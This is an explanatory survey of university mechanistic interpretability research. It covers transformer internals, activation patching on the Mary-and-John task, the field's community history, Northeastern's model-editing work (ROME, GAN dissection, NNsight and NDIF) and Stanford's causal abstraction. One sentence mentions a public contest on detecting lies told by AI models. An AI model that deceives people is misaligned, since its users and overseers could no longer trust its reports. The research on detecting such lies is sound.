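# University research groups that adopted mechanistic interpretability

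## What mechanistic interpretability is and how universities came to it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody designs the computations it produces, which are encoded in millions or billions of numerical weights. Researchers in the field try to recover these computations in a form that a person can follow. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the field from older interpretability work, in which some researchers built models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees, and others asked why a model had made one particular decision. Mechanistic interpretability researchers ask how a model solves a whole class of problems. Under the review's practical test, a person understands a network's decision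 process if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or control or improve the network.

University groups began taking up mechanistic interpretability in large numbers from about 2022, bringing research habits from linguistics, causal inference, physics and neuroscience. They share a small set of concepts, nearly all of which concern one kind of neural network.

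### Inside a transformer

That network is the transformer, the design behind current language models. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, but every layer reads from it, so an early layer can pass information to a much later one.

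A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from some token positions to others. For the token at position $i$, a head computes

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ fix what the head reads and how it writes the result. The shares come from comparing a "query" vector at position $i$ with a "key" vector at position $j$. Where a head reads from is therefore separable from what it copies, and researchers can study the two one at a time.

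The MLP layer comes next and transforms each token's vector independently of the others. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores, called logits, determine the probabilities of the next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Activations are the numbers a network computes at a given point for a given input.

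### Features, circuits and probes

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier at OpenAI and proposed that features correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. One of their main examples was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. As they rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of the original, and the copy behaved much like the original.

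Other neurons were harder to interpret. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no visible common theme. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the link between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues suspected that the network spreads each feature over many neurons to represent more features than it has neurons. They called this superposition.

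A circuit is a small set of connected components that accounts for a network's behaviour on one task. *Zoom In* used features as the components. Later work on language models mostly used attention heads and MLP layers, which are coarser but easier to find.

The idea that features are directions became the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode features as directions or flat subspaces of their activations. Two common tools rely on it. A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to read a property from activations, such as whether a noun is plural. A successful probe is evidence that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Even the evidence of presence can be misleading. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?* that many early probing methods appeared to extract more from random vectors than from trained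 ones. The other tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction has one meaning, whereas a neuron can have several. Like a probe, an SAE only describes what the activations contain, so researchers have to intervene on the network to learn what the directions do.

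### Activation patching on one sentence

The usual intervention is activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation from one run with the activation from another and measure how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026), an account for non-experts, explains that this applies causal mediation analysis, where the experimenter sets an intermediate variable to the value it would have had under a different input.

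The standard practice task is indirect object identification. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the University of California, Berkeley, studied it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this pattern, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

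Two prompts from *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, illustrate the arithmetic. The first is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The second is identical except that Mary gives the bag, so the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small scores +3.34 on the first prompt and −3.20 on the second.

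1. Run the first prompt and store all its activations.
2. Run the second prompt and note the score, −3.20.
3. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite one activation, say the output of a single head at the last word, with the stored one.
4. Compare the new score with the two old ones, then repeat for every other head and position.

If the score stays at −3.20, restoring that activation alone does not help bring back the first answer. If it rises to +3.34, restoring that activation was enough to change the answer from "John" to "Mary". A score of zero would mean the patch closed 3.20 of the 6.54 gap, or 49%. The difference between two logits is a convenient measure because it cancels whatever affects both names equally, such as the model's tendency to continue with a person. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends it because it can also reveal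 components that push against the right answer.

The direction of the copy affects which components the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that copying an activation from the good run into the bad one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the bad run into the good one tests whether it is necessary. If the answer depends on components A and B both being right, restoring only one of them does nothing, so the experimenter has to spoil them to find them. If A or B alone would be enough, the restoring experiment finds them and the spoiling experiment misses them. The choice of prompts also limits the result. A patch can only locate what differs between the two sentences, so it misses the machinery that they share, including whatever makes a name likely in that position.

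Wang and colleagues used path patching, a finer version in which the replaced activation reaches only chosen later components. They worked back from the output and identified 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some of these heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has already occurred. Others carry that signal to the last word, where it shifts the attention of a third group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

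The circuit is a good partial explanation of one behaviour in a small model. When the researchers replaced the heads outside it with average values, it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. The researchers also used the circuit to predict that if the model relies on detecting the duplicated name, repeating Mary's name should cause errors. Inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, though the researchers concede that somebody could have found this trick without the circuit. However, knocking out all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. A deliberate search also found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the full model behave very differently. The researchers left most of the MLP layers unexplained, although these layers are collectively indispensable to the task. Researchers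 still test methods on the circuit, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

In the 1970s, the vision researchers David Marr and Tomaso Poggio argued that an information-processing system can be analysed at several levels. Marr's later version has three: the problem the system solves, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. Here the problem is to name the person who receives the drink. The steps are to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. The parts are the 26 heads, if a network's components count as its hardware. A mechanistic explanation shows which parts carry out which steps. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, language researchers sometimes spoke of "mechanisms" in this sense before the field had a name.

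### Two communities and one word

These researchers had started several years earlier. Saphra and Wiegreffe date focused analyses of linguistic structure in neural language models to 2016, when researchers usually studied the LSTM, an older network that reads a sentence one word at a time. The work belonged to natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. It got its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, in Brussels on 1 November 2018, and Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi (2018) edited the proceedings. Their report on the workshop, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), lists approaches that are still familiar, such as systematically changing a network's input and trying to decode linguistic knowledge from its intermediate representations. By 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics had opened a track for interpretability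 at its main conference.

In image recognition, the dominant method was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a classifier's decision. By 2020, a series of critical papers had made researchers wary of it. Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom In*, coined "mechanistic interpretability" that year to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, as he has since confirmed. This was a real contrast in computer vision but less of one in language research, where people had been studying the internals of networks all along.

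Researchers began applying the term to language models anyway. Several of the researchers left OpenAI for Anthropic, and in December 2021 Elhage and colleagues described the aim as reverse engineering a transformer the way a programmer recovers readable source code from a compiled program. They studied toy models with at most two layers and no MLP layers and found, among other things, induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. Given "ABABA", these heads find an earlier "A" and copy the "B" that came after it. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are generally reluctant to credit work as new, acknowledge that the later work on these heads went beyond what language researchers had done, because it explained how pairs of heads interact as well as what individual heads do.

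A second community formed around this work. Many of its members came from outside NLP or outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models might pose an existential risk and that understanding them better could reduce it. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it could speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed.

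When the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, the language researchers complained that they were presenting old ideas as new. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion said that one prominent paper had ignored about five years of relevant work. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". For example, in a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda credited activation patching to a paper from the same year on locating facts in language models, although two groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

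The complaint was fair about that guide but too sweeping as a description of the whole community. Wang and colleagues acknowledged one of the 2020 papers in the same year as the guide, and Heimersheim and Nanda later cited both groups. Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the natural language processing side of the quarrel, and much of their evidence for it consists of social media posts by members of that side. Their dates are solid, but they have less evidence for their account of how the newcomers saw things.

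Out of this history they distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability":

- The narrow technical meaning covers research that finds causal mechanisms, at the level of a network's intermediate representations, which explain all or part of the way from input to output.
- The broad technical meaning covers any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations or weights.
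- The narrow cultural meaning covers whatever comes out of the community that formed around Olah's term.
- The broad cultural meaning covers all interpretability research in AI, above all on language models.

The study of Mary and John fits all four meanings. A probe that finds grammatical number in a network's activations fits the broad technical meaning, but it fits the narrow technical one only if somebody also intervenes on what it found. The broad cultural meaning includes even saliency maps, which Olah wanted to exclude. A stricter standard than any of the four requires a complete causal path from input to output, and most early work in the field, including the work on induction heads, would fail it.

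Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why language researchers adopted the "mechanistic" label even though they had reason to resent it. Students asked for the subject by name, and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, had given millions in grants for it. An increase in "mechanistic" papers from universities is therefore partly due to researchers using a new name for the kind of work they already did.

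### The university groups

Attendance at meetings is better evidence of growth, since people have to turn up. The New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop first met in 2024. The schedule (NEMI, 2024) lists Max Tegmark of MIT opening the day, David Bau of Northeastern closing it, and Martin Wattenberg of Harvard and Belinkov on a panel in between, so both communities were represented. Posters came from Brown and the Technion as well as from the Boston universities. The third workshop, on 14 August 2026, drew over 100 submissions and nearly 300 attendees, according to Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026). The university calls this significant growth over previous years but gives no figures for those years. By comparison, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno) puts attendance at a 2025 workshop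 of the worldwide NeurIPS conference at over 600. A regional meeting nearly half that size is large, though some attendees came from industry and others from as far away as California and the Netherlands.

Europe also has its own groups, and university and company research often overlap there too. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a software library for finding circuits made of features, came from researchers at the University of Amsterdam and Anthropic. The table shows where each group comes from and the kind of explanation it tends to accept. The groups differ in emphasis, and many papers from one would satisfy researchers in another.

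| Group | Some of its researchers | Home tradition | What it tends to accept as an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern | David Bau | Computer vision, model editing | An internal component whose alteration changes the model's behaviour in the predicted way |
| Stanford | Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard | Linguistics, philosophy, causal inference | A simpler algorithm that responds to interventions as the network does (causal abstraction) |
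| Technion and Tel Aviv | Yonatan Belinkov, Mor Geva | NLP | A traced route by which the model builds up a word or retrieves a fact, layer by layer |
| MIT | Max Tegmark | Physics | A compact mathematical or geometric structure in what the model has learned |
| Harvard, Kempner Institute | Martin Wattenberg | Neuroscience, data visualisation | A decomposition of activations into features that people can inspect and compare |
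| Brown | Ellie Pavlick | Cognitive science, linguistics | An internal part that does the job a theory of mind assigns to it |
| Amsterdam and other European universities outside Britain | Michael Hanna | NLP, multilingual research | An attribution of the output to particular inputs and components, where possible across languages |

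## Northeastern tests explanations by changing the model

David Bau leads an interpretability lab at Northeastern University in Boston. He and his students test an explanation of part of a network by editing that part and checking whether the model changes as the explanation predicts. For example, if a particular layer stores the location of Seattle's Space Needle, they should be able to edit that layer so that the model places the tower in Paris. The model should then give the new answer however the question is worded, and still place every other Seattle landmark in Seattle.

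Editing a model can prove an explanation wrong in ways that describing it cannot. If editing a part of the model doesn't change its output, either the model does not use that part or it keeps the same information somewhere else. If unrelated answers change too, the part does more than the explanation claims. A probe cannot reveal either problem because it does not change the model. In a recorded talk, Bau (2026) said this is why he traces causes through a network. He wants to know which information determines the output, not only which information is present.

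Being able to change a model does not prove that someone understands it. People routinely fine-tune models, which means training them further on new examples, without understanding how they work. An edit is therefore evidence of understanding only if it is precise. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that inserting a new fact "with both generalization and specificity would demonstrate fine-grained understanding" of how the model stores facts.

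The standard would be familiar to a programmer, and Bau worked as one for two decades. His CV lists engineering jobs at Microsoft, BEA Systems and Google between 1993 and 2015, when he began a doctorate at MIT under the computer vision researcher Antonio Torralba. He finished in 2021, spent a year in Martin Wattenberg's lab at Harvard and moved to Northeastern in 2022. In a blog post about his first MIT paper on neural networks, Bau (2017) described the wider problem as how people can continue to understand and control increasingly complex systems. He began by measuring how much of a network a person could interpret.

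### From labelling units to switching them off

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied individual units of image classifiers in *Network Dissection*. Each unit produces a coarse map of the picture, with high values where it responds. The researchers combined several image collections in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel, and added an automatically generated colour name for every pixel. They then scored each unit on how well its map marked out one kind of labelled region.

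For each unit $k$ they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all image locations. They enlarged the unit's map to the size of the picture and kept the region above the threshold, $M_k$. They compared this with the labelled region $L_c$ for every concept $c$, using intersection over union, summed over the images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

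If a unit's regions cover 10,000 pixels, the lamps in the same images cover 15,000, and the two share 5,000, their union is 20,000 pixels and the score is 5,000/20,000, or 0.25. The researchers counted a unit as a detector if its score exceeded 0.04. This is a low threshold, but they report that the ranking of networks remained stable at other thresholds.

People checked the automatic labels for units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, counting only units they could interpret themselves. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human-written ones. The method cannot find a concept that nobody has labelled, and few of the available labels suited the simple patterns in early layers.

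Bau and colleagues found that single units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer matched more human concepts than random mixtures of those units did, although earlier research had suggested that single units were no more meaningful. They replaced the layer's 256 units with 256 random mixtures, using a rotation that the next layer can undo exactly, so the network lost no ability to classify. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Training had therefore aligned some concepts with individual units, even though the network could have classified just as well without that alignment. The test compared units only with random directions, so it does not show whether carefully chosen directions would do better than units.

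Overlap is also only a correlation. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators trained against a second network that tries to tell their pictures from real ones. They wanted to know whether particular units make trees appear in a picture. Finding information about trees in the generator's layers would not answer this, because those layers necessarily contain everything needed to draw the picture.

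They forced a set of units to zero in some runs and to a fixed value typical of the object in others. They then used a separate network to measure how much of the picture showed the object. The average causal effect of a set of units $U$ on an object $c$ is

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

where $s_c$ measures the presence of the object in the picture $x$. Trying every possible set of units would take far too long. The researchers instead gave each unit a dial between 0 and 1 and adjusted all the dials together to maximise the effect, with a penalty that favoured small sets.

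In a model that generates images of conference rooms, switching off 20 of the 512 units in one layer removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 were switched off. Tables and chairs only shrank when 20 units were switched off to remove them. Bau and colleagues suspect the model has learned that chairs are part of what defines a conference room, while people are optional.

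They also used the method to repair flaws in the model's images. In about ten minutes of looking through sample images, they found 20 units associated with visible flaws. Switching these off improved a standard measure of realism, on which lower is better, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement depended on which units were switched off.

Forcing 20 "door" units on made a door appear on a building's wall, with a suitable size and style, but the same edit produced no door in the sky or on a tree. This failure was informative because an explanation based only on the door units would have predicted doors everywhere. Some later layer must suppress the door when the surroundings are wrong, but the researchers could not say how.

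### A layer as a memory

Forcing a unit on or off lasts only as long as the experimenter keeps intervening. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, changed the weights themselves, so that every later picture would follow a new rule. They viewed a layer as an associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. The weight matrix $W$ receives a key $k$, which represents a context such as the top of a tower, and returns a value $v$, which represents what to draw there:

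$$v \approx Wk$$

If the keys all have length one and are perpendicular to one another, the matrix $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$ returns every value exactly, because multiplying it by one key cancels the terms for all the others. Real keys overlap, so writing a new value for one key also changes what the matrix returns for the others. The mathematical task is to keep those changes as small as possible.

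A user copies an object from one generated picture, pastes it into another and marks a few similar places where the rule should apply. In one example, the user copies a rider's helmet onto a horse's head and marks the heads of several more horses. After about eight seconds of computation, the generator draws hats on horses of many types and in many poses. Another edit makes treetops grow out of church towers. Shibani Santurkar, Bau and colleagues then applied the method to image classifiers in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021). In one case, they used a few pictures of cars to make a classifier treat wooden wheels as ordinary ones, and tested the change on other kinds of vehicle.

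### ROME finds a fact and rewrites it

Meng and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. They used causal tracing to look for the place where the model recalls a fact, and Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to change the fact there. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that damages the prompt with noise instead of using a second sentence. Earlier work had already applied the underlying method, causal mediation analysis, to language models. Some of that work was by Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, who also co-authored the ROME paper.

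1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and store every activation. Note the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" as they enter the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the stored state at one token and one layer. Let all later computation proceed as usual.
4. Record how much of the lost probability returns, then do the same for every other token and layer.

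The researchers did this for 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, already completed correctly. The model gave the right word an average probability of 27.0%, which the noise cut to 8.5%. Some of the states that restored the answer were at the end of the prompt, just before the prediction, as expected. The others were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which in this example is the end of "Needle". Restoring a single state there, at layer 15, recovered an average of 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost.

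Meng and colleagues tested the two parts of a layer separately, restoring the outputs of the MLP layers in some runs and of the attention heads in others. Restoring one layer's output did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They also restored an early state while holding the MLP layers at their noisy values. The early state then lost its effect, which suggests that it matters because the MLP layers process it afterwards. Holding attention fixed produced no such change.

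They therefore proposed that a middle MLP layer receives a vector that identifies the subject and adds what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the sentence. This pattern is an average, and individual facts differ from it. For example, the decisive word is "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric and "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player.

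The edit takes the second matrix of one MLP layer as the memory. To find the key $k_*$ for the Space Needle, the researchers record what enters this matrix at the last token of the name, averaged over 50 short random beginnings. To find the value $v_*$, they search for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris". A second term in the search holds steady the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a", so that the tower moves to Paris without turning into something else. They then change the weights:

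$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the value the researchers want the layer to return and the value it returns now. They use Wikipedia text to estimate the matrix $C = KK^{\top}$, which summarises the keys $K$ that the layer receives in ordinary text. Including $C$ reduces the change along directions that other keys use heavily. The added matrix has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single vector.

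Two dimensions are enough to show this. Let the layer hold two other keys, $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and let $W$ be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Let the Space Needle's key be $k_* = (1,1)$. The layer now returns $(1,1)$, which stands for Seattle, and the editor wants $v_* = (1,3)$, which stands for Paris. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad C^{-1}k_* = \begin{pmatrix}0.25\\1\end{pmatrix}, \quad \Lambda = \frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1.6\end{pmatrix}$$

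$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.4&1.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&2.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix sends $(1,1)$ to $(1,3)$, as intended. It also shifts the outputs for the two other keys by 0.8 and 1.6, so the squared errors add up to 3.2. An edit that ignored $C$ would shift them by 2 and 1, for a total of 5. The formula gives the smallest possible total, but it can't reach zero in this example because a third key in two dimensions has to overlap with the others. A real layer has thousands of dimensions but many more keys than dimensions, so some overlap remains there too.

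Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to measure the damage. It is a set of 21,919 false statements with rephrased prompts and questions about similar subjects. The table gives results for 7,500 of the statements on GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the model assigns a higher probability to the new false answer than to the true one, and the last shows how often it still assigns a higher probability to the true answer about a similar subject.

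| Method | New fact, original wording | New fact, rephrased | Neighbouring facts intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limits on the weight change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Every method could make the model produce the new statement. However, ordinary fine-tuning also corrupted the model's output about related subjects, and the change made by limited fine-tuning often didn't carry over to new wordings. After the researchers used ROME to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model's text credited him with inventing the first vaccine. It still gave fellow physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, the same error it made before the edit. Two rival methods caused the model to describe Millikan as a medical scientist. Fifteen volunteers compared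 samples and found ROME's text more consistent with the new statement than the text from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

The edit also tests the tracing. The researchers tried it at every combination of layer and token. It worked best at the last subject token and generalised most strongly at layer 18, inside the region that tracing had picked out. This agreement holds on average, but *Does Localization Inform Editing* (2023) reports that tracing does not predict which layer is best to edit. With ROME, Meng and colleagues could write a fact into a single MLP layer, although they had to restore ten to see an effect in tracing. They conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact. If so, a successful edit shows where a fact can be written, but not necessarily where the model stored the old one.

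ROME also rewrites something narrower than a fact in the everyday sense, which a person would need to hear only once. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

Later in 2022, Bau's group released a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), Arnab Sen Sharma, David Atkinson and Bau tried the rank-one update on several matrices of Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. The lab also adapted the editing method to text-to-image generators, where it changes the links between words and visual concepts.

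### Moving a procedure from one prompt to another

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot, cold; big, small; tall", it will usually continue with "short", even though the prompt never mentions opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Eric Todd, Bau and colleagues looked for where the model represents the task itself. According to the lab's project summaries, they used causal mediation analysis and found that a small number of attention heads carry the information about which task to perform, in the form of a vector.

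The researchers then inserted this vector into very different contexts, including ordinary prose, and the model performed the task there. This is a stricter test than restoring an answer in the prompt that the vector came from, because the new context contains none of the examples. The researchers found that function vectors seem to encode the possible output words, but also trigger computations that simple arithmetic on word vectors does not reproduce, which suggests that they do more than make certain words likelier. The researchers could also compose tasks by adding and subtracting the vectors.

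In a related experiment, Nikhil Prakash, Bau and colleagues studied a model's ability to remember which thing is where, called entity tracking, before and after fine-tuning improved it. They found that the circuit in the fine-tuned model already existed in the original and that its parts had kept their roles. If so, the original should be able to use the fine-tuned model's activations, and its performance did improve when the researchers patched them in.

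The lab's recent papers concern more elaborate procedures. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. The two kinds work together when a model copies text. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, as a person might copy an unfamiliar word letter by letter. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word. They also help the model translate, where the meaning stays the same but the tokens change.

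Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied how a model picks the fruit out of a list. They found attention heads that attend to the fruit because their query vectors encode the condition "is a fruit", and named them filter heads. When the researchers moved these query states into a prompt with another list, the model applied the old condition to the new items. This worked across formats and languages, and even when the second prompt set a different task. But when the question comes before the list, the model can instead check each item as it processes it and store a flag in that item's representation. Experiments that move only the query states would miss this second method.

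Tracking beliefs requires several such steps. Suppose Ann puts a key in a drawer and leaves, and Ben then moves it to a box. A reader has to keep Ann's view apart from Ben's to know where she thinks the key is. Prakash and colleagues (2026) found that language models attach reference identifiers to the characters, objects and states in a story and use them in a process the paper calls lookbacks. The model first uses the identifiers to find the right state, then goes back again to retrieve the answer. When it matters what one character can see of another's actions, a further step brings in that information. Belinkov is a co-author of this paper too, as is Atticus Geiger, who helped develop causal abstraction.

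*In-Context Algebra* (2026), by Todd and colleagues, studies a model trained on sequences whose tokens have no fixed meaning. Each token is a variable defined only by its relations to the other tokens, so the model has to work out the rules again for each sequence. It learned symbolic strategies based on a few of these relations, whereas researchers have found geometric representations in tasks with ordinary numbers. An explanation of how a model adds numbers may therefore not apply to a task with the same algebra but unfamiliar symbols.

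These studies explain computations in terms of the attention heads and hidden states involved. The lab has also contributed to work on sparse feature circuits, whose components are directions found by sparse autoencoders.

### NNsight and NDIF

All these experiments need access to a model's internals, which commercial services do not give, and enough hardware to run the model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Much stronger open models existed by then, but they were not used more partly because of their size. A model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of GPU memory, so it has to be spread over several machines.

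NNsight is a free software library that separates the experiment from the machinery that runs the model. One of its examples uses Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with the prompt "The truth is the". The experiment sets three neurons in one MLP layer to 10, which makes the model invert its meaning and answer "lie", for instance, where it would have said "truth". After a few lines that load the model and name the neurons, the experiment itself is this:

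```python
with lm.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
```

NNsight records the indented lines as Python reads them, but doesn't run them yet. It stores them as an intervention graph, a list of operations with connections that show where each one reads from the model and where it writes back. An operation can't read a value that depends on its own result, because that would make the computation circular. When the block ends, the library runs the graph on the user's computer or, with `remote=True`, sends it elsewhere as a text file. Other researchers can store that file and rerun the experiment.

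The remote computer belongs to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Bau directs. On an ordinary research cluster, each user reserves machines and loads a private copy of the model. NDIF keeps one copy loaded and runs many users' graphs on it. If the model is too large for one machine, each machine holds a slice of the weights and receives the whole graph. NDIF returns only the values users asked to save, which avoids sending large activations over the network at every step.

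Bau announced the project in May 2024 with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation, for researchers in any field that AI affects. They could already use a laptop to read and change the activations and gradients of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed the system for models as large as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and Bau's curriculum vitae now lists trillion-parameter models as the goal. NDIF also offers engineering fellowships and is running a public contest with Cadenza Labs on detecting lies by AI models. The service can host only models whose developers publish the weights, so its users cannot edit the closed models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

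## Stanford matches a network to a simpler algorithm

Bau's group finds out what a part of a network does by changing it. A group at Stanford University instead starts by writing down a simple algorithm that solves the same task as the network. They then intervene on both and check whether the two respond in the same way. If they do, the group accepts the algorithm as an explanation of the network.

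The founders came from fields that study human language and reasoning. Christopher Potts is a linguist, Thomas Icard is a philosopher, and Noah Goodman works in psychology and computer science. Icard and Potts supervised Atticus Geiger, who earned his doctorate in the linguistics department with the dissertation *Uncovering and inducing interpretable causal structure in deep learning models* (2023).

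### Why the group wanted a definition first

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that researchers already have, in one sense, a complete causal explanation of any network whose weights they can inspect, since every output follows from those weights by known arithmetic. But this explanation doesn't help a person understand what the network is doing. It is often easy to write a short algorithm that gives the same answers, though the network may reach them in some other way, which would make the algorithm a "just-so" story. The group therefore wanted to settle when a short algorithm truly describes a network before they began collecting descriptions.

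Cognitive scientists face the same problem with people. One child may add by counting and another from memory, so correct sums do not show which procedure a child used, and a record of every nerve impulse would be too detailed to interpret. The Stanford group works between behavior and low-level activity, at what Marr called the level of representation and algorithm.

They also borrow from philosophy the idea that an explanation can be too detailed to be right. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that crimson caused the peck would be misleading, because scarlet would have had the same effect. Similarly, an explanation that cites exact activation values is often too detailed, because many other values would have led to the same output.

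### Swapping one intermediate result

The definition uses causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each one can take, and a rule for computing each variable from others. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value, and the remaining rules then determine everything downstream. An algorithm is a causal model, and so is a neural network, with its activations as the variables. Experimenters can read and set every variable in a network exactly, which they can't do with the weather or an economy.

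*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network, as a person might, first adds $x$ and $y$ and then adds $z$, holding $x+y$ at some internal location $L$. Testing this requires a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and a source input, say (4, 5, 6).

1. Run the algorithm on the source and note that $x+y$ is 9.
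2. Run the algorithm on the base, which would normally give 6, but fix $x+y$ at 9. The output is now 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source and store its activations at $L$.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite the activations at $L$ with the stored ones, and check whether the output is 12.

This is an interchange intervention. Steps 3 and 4 are ordinary activation patching, and steps 1 and 2 add an exact prediction of its effect. If the prediction is wrong, an output of 6 would mean that the swap had no effect. An output of 9 would suggest that $L$ holds only $x$, because 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and an output of 15 would suggest that it holds all three digits.

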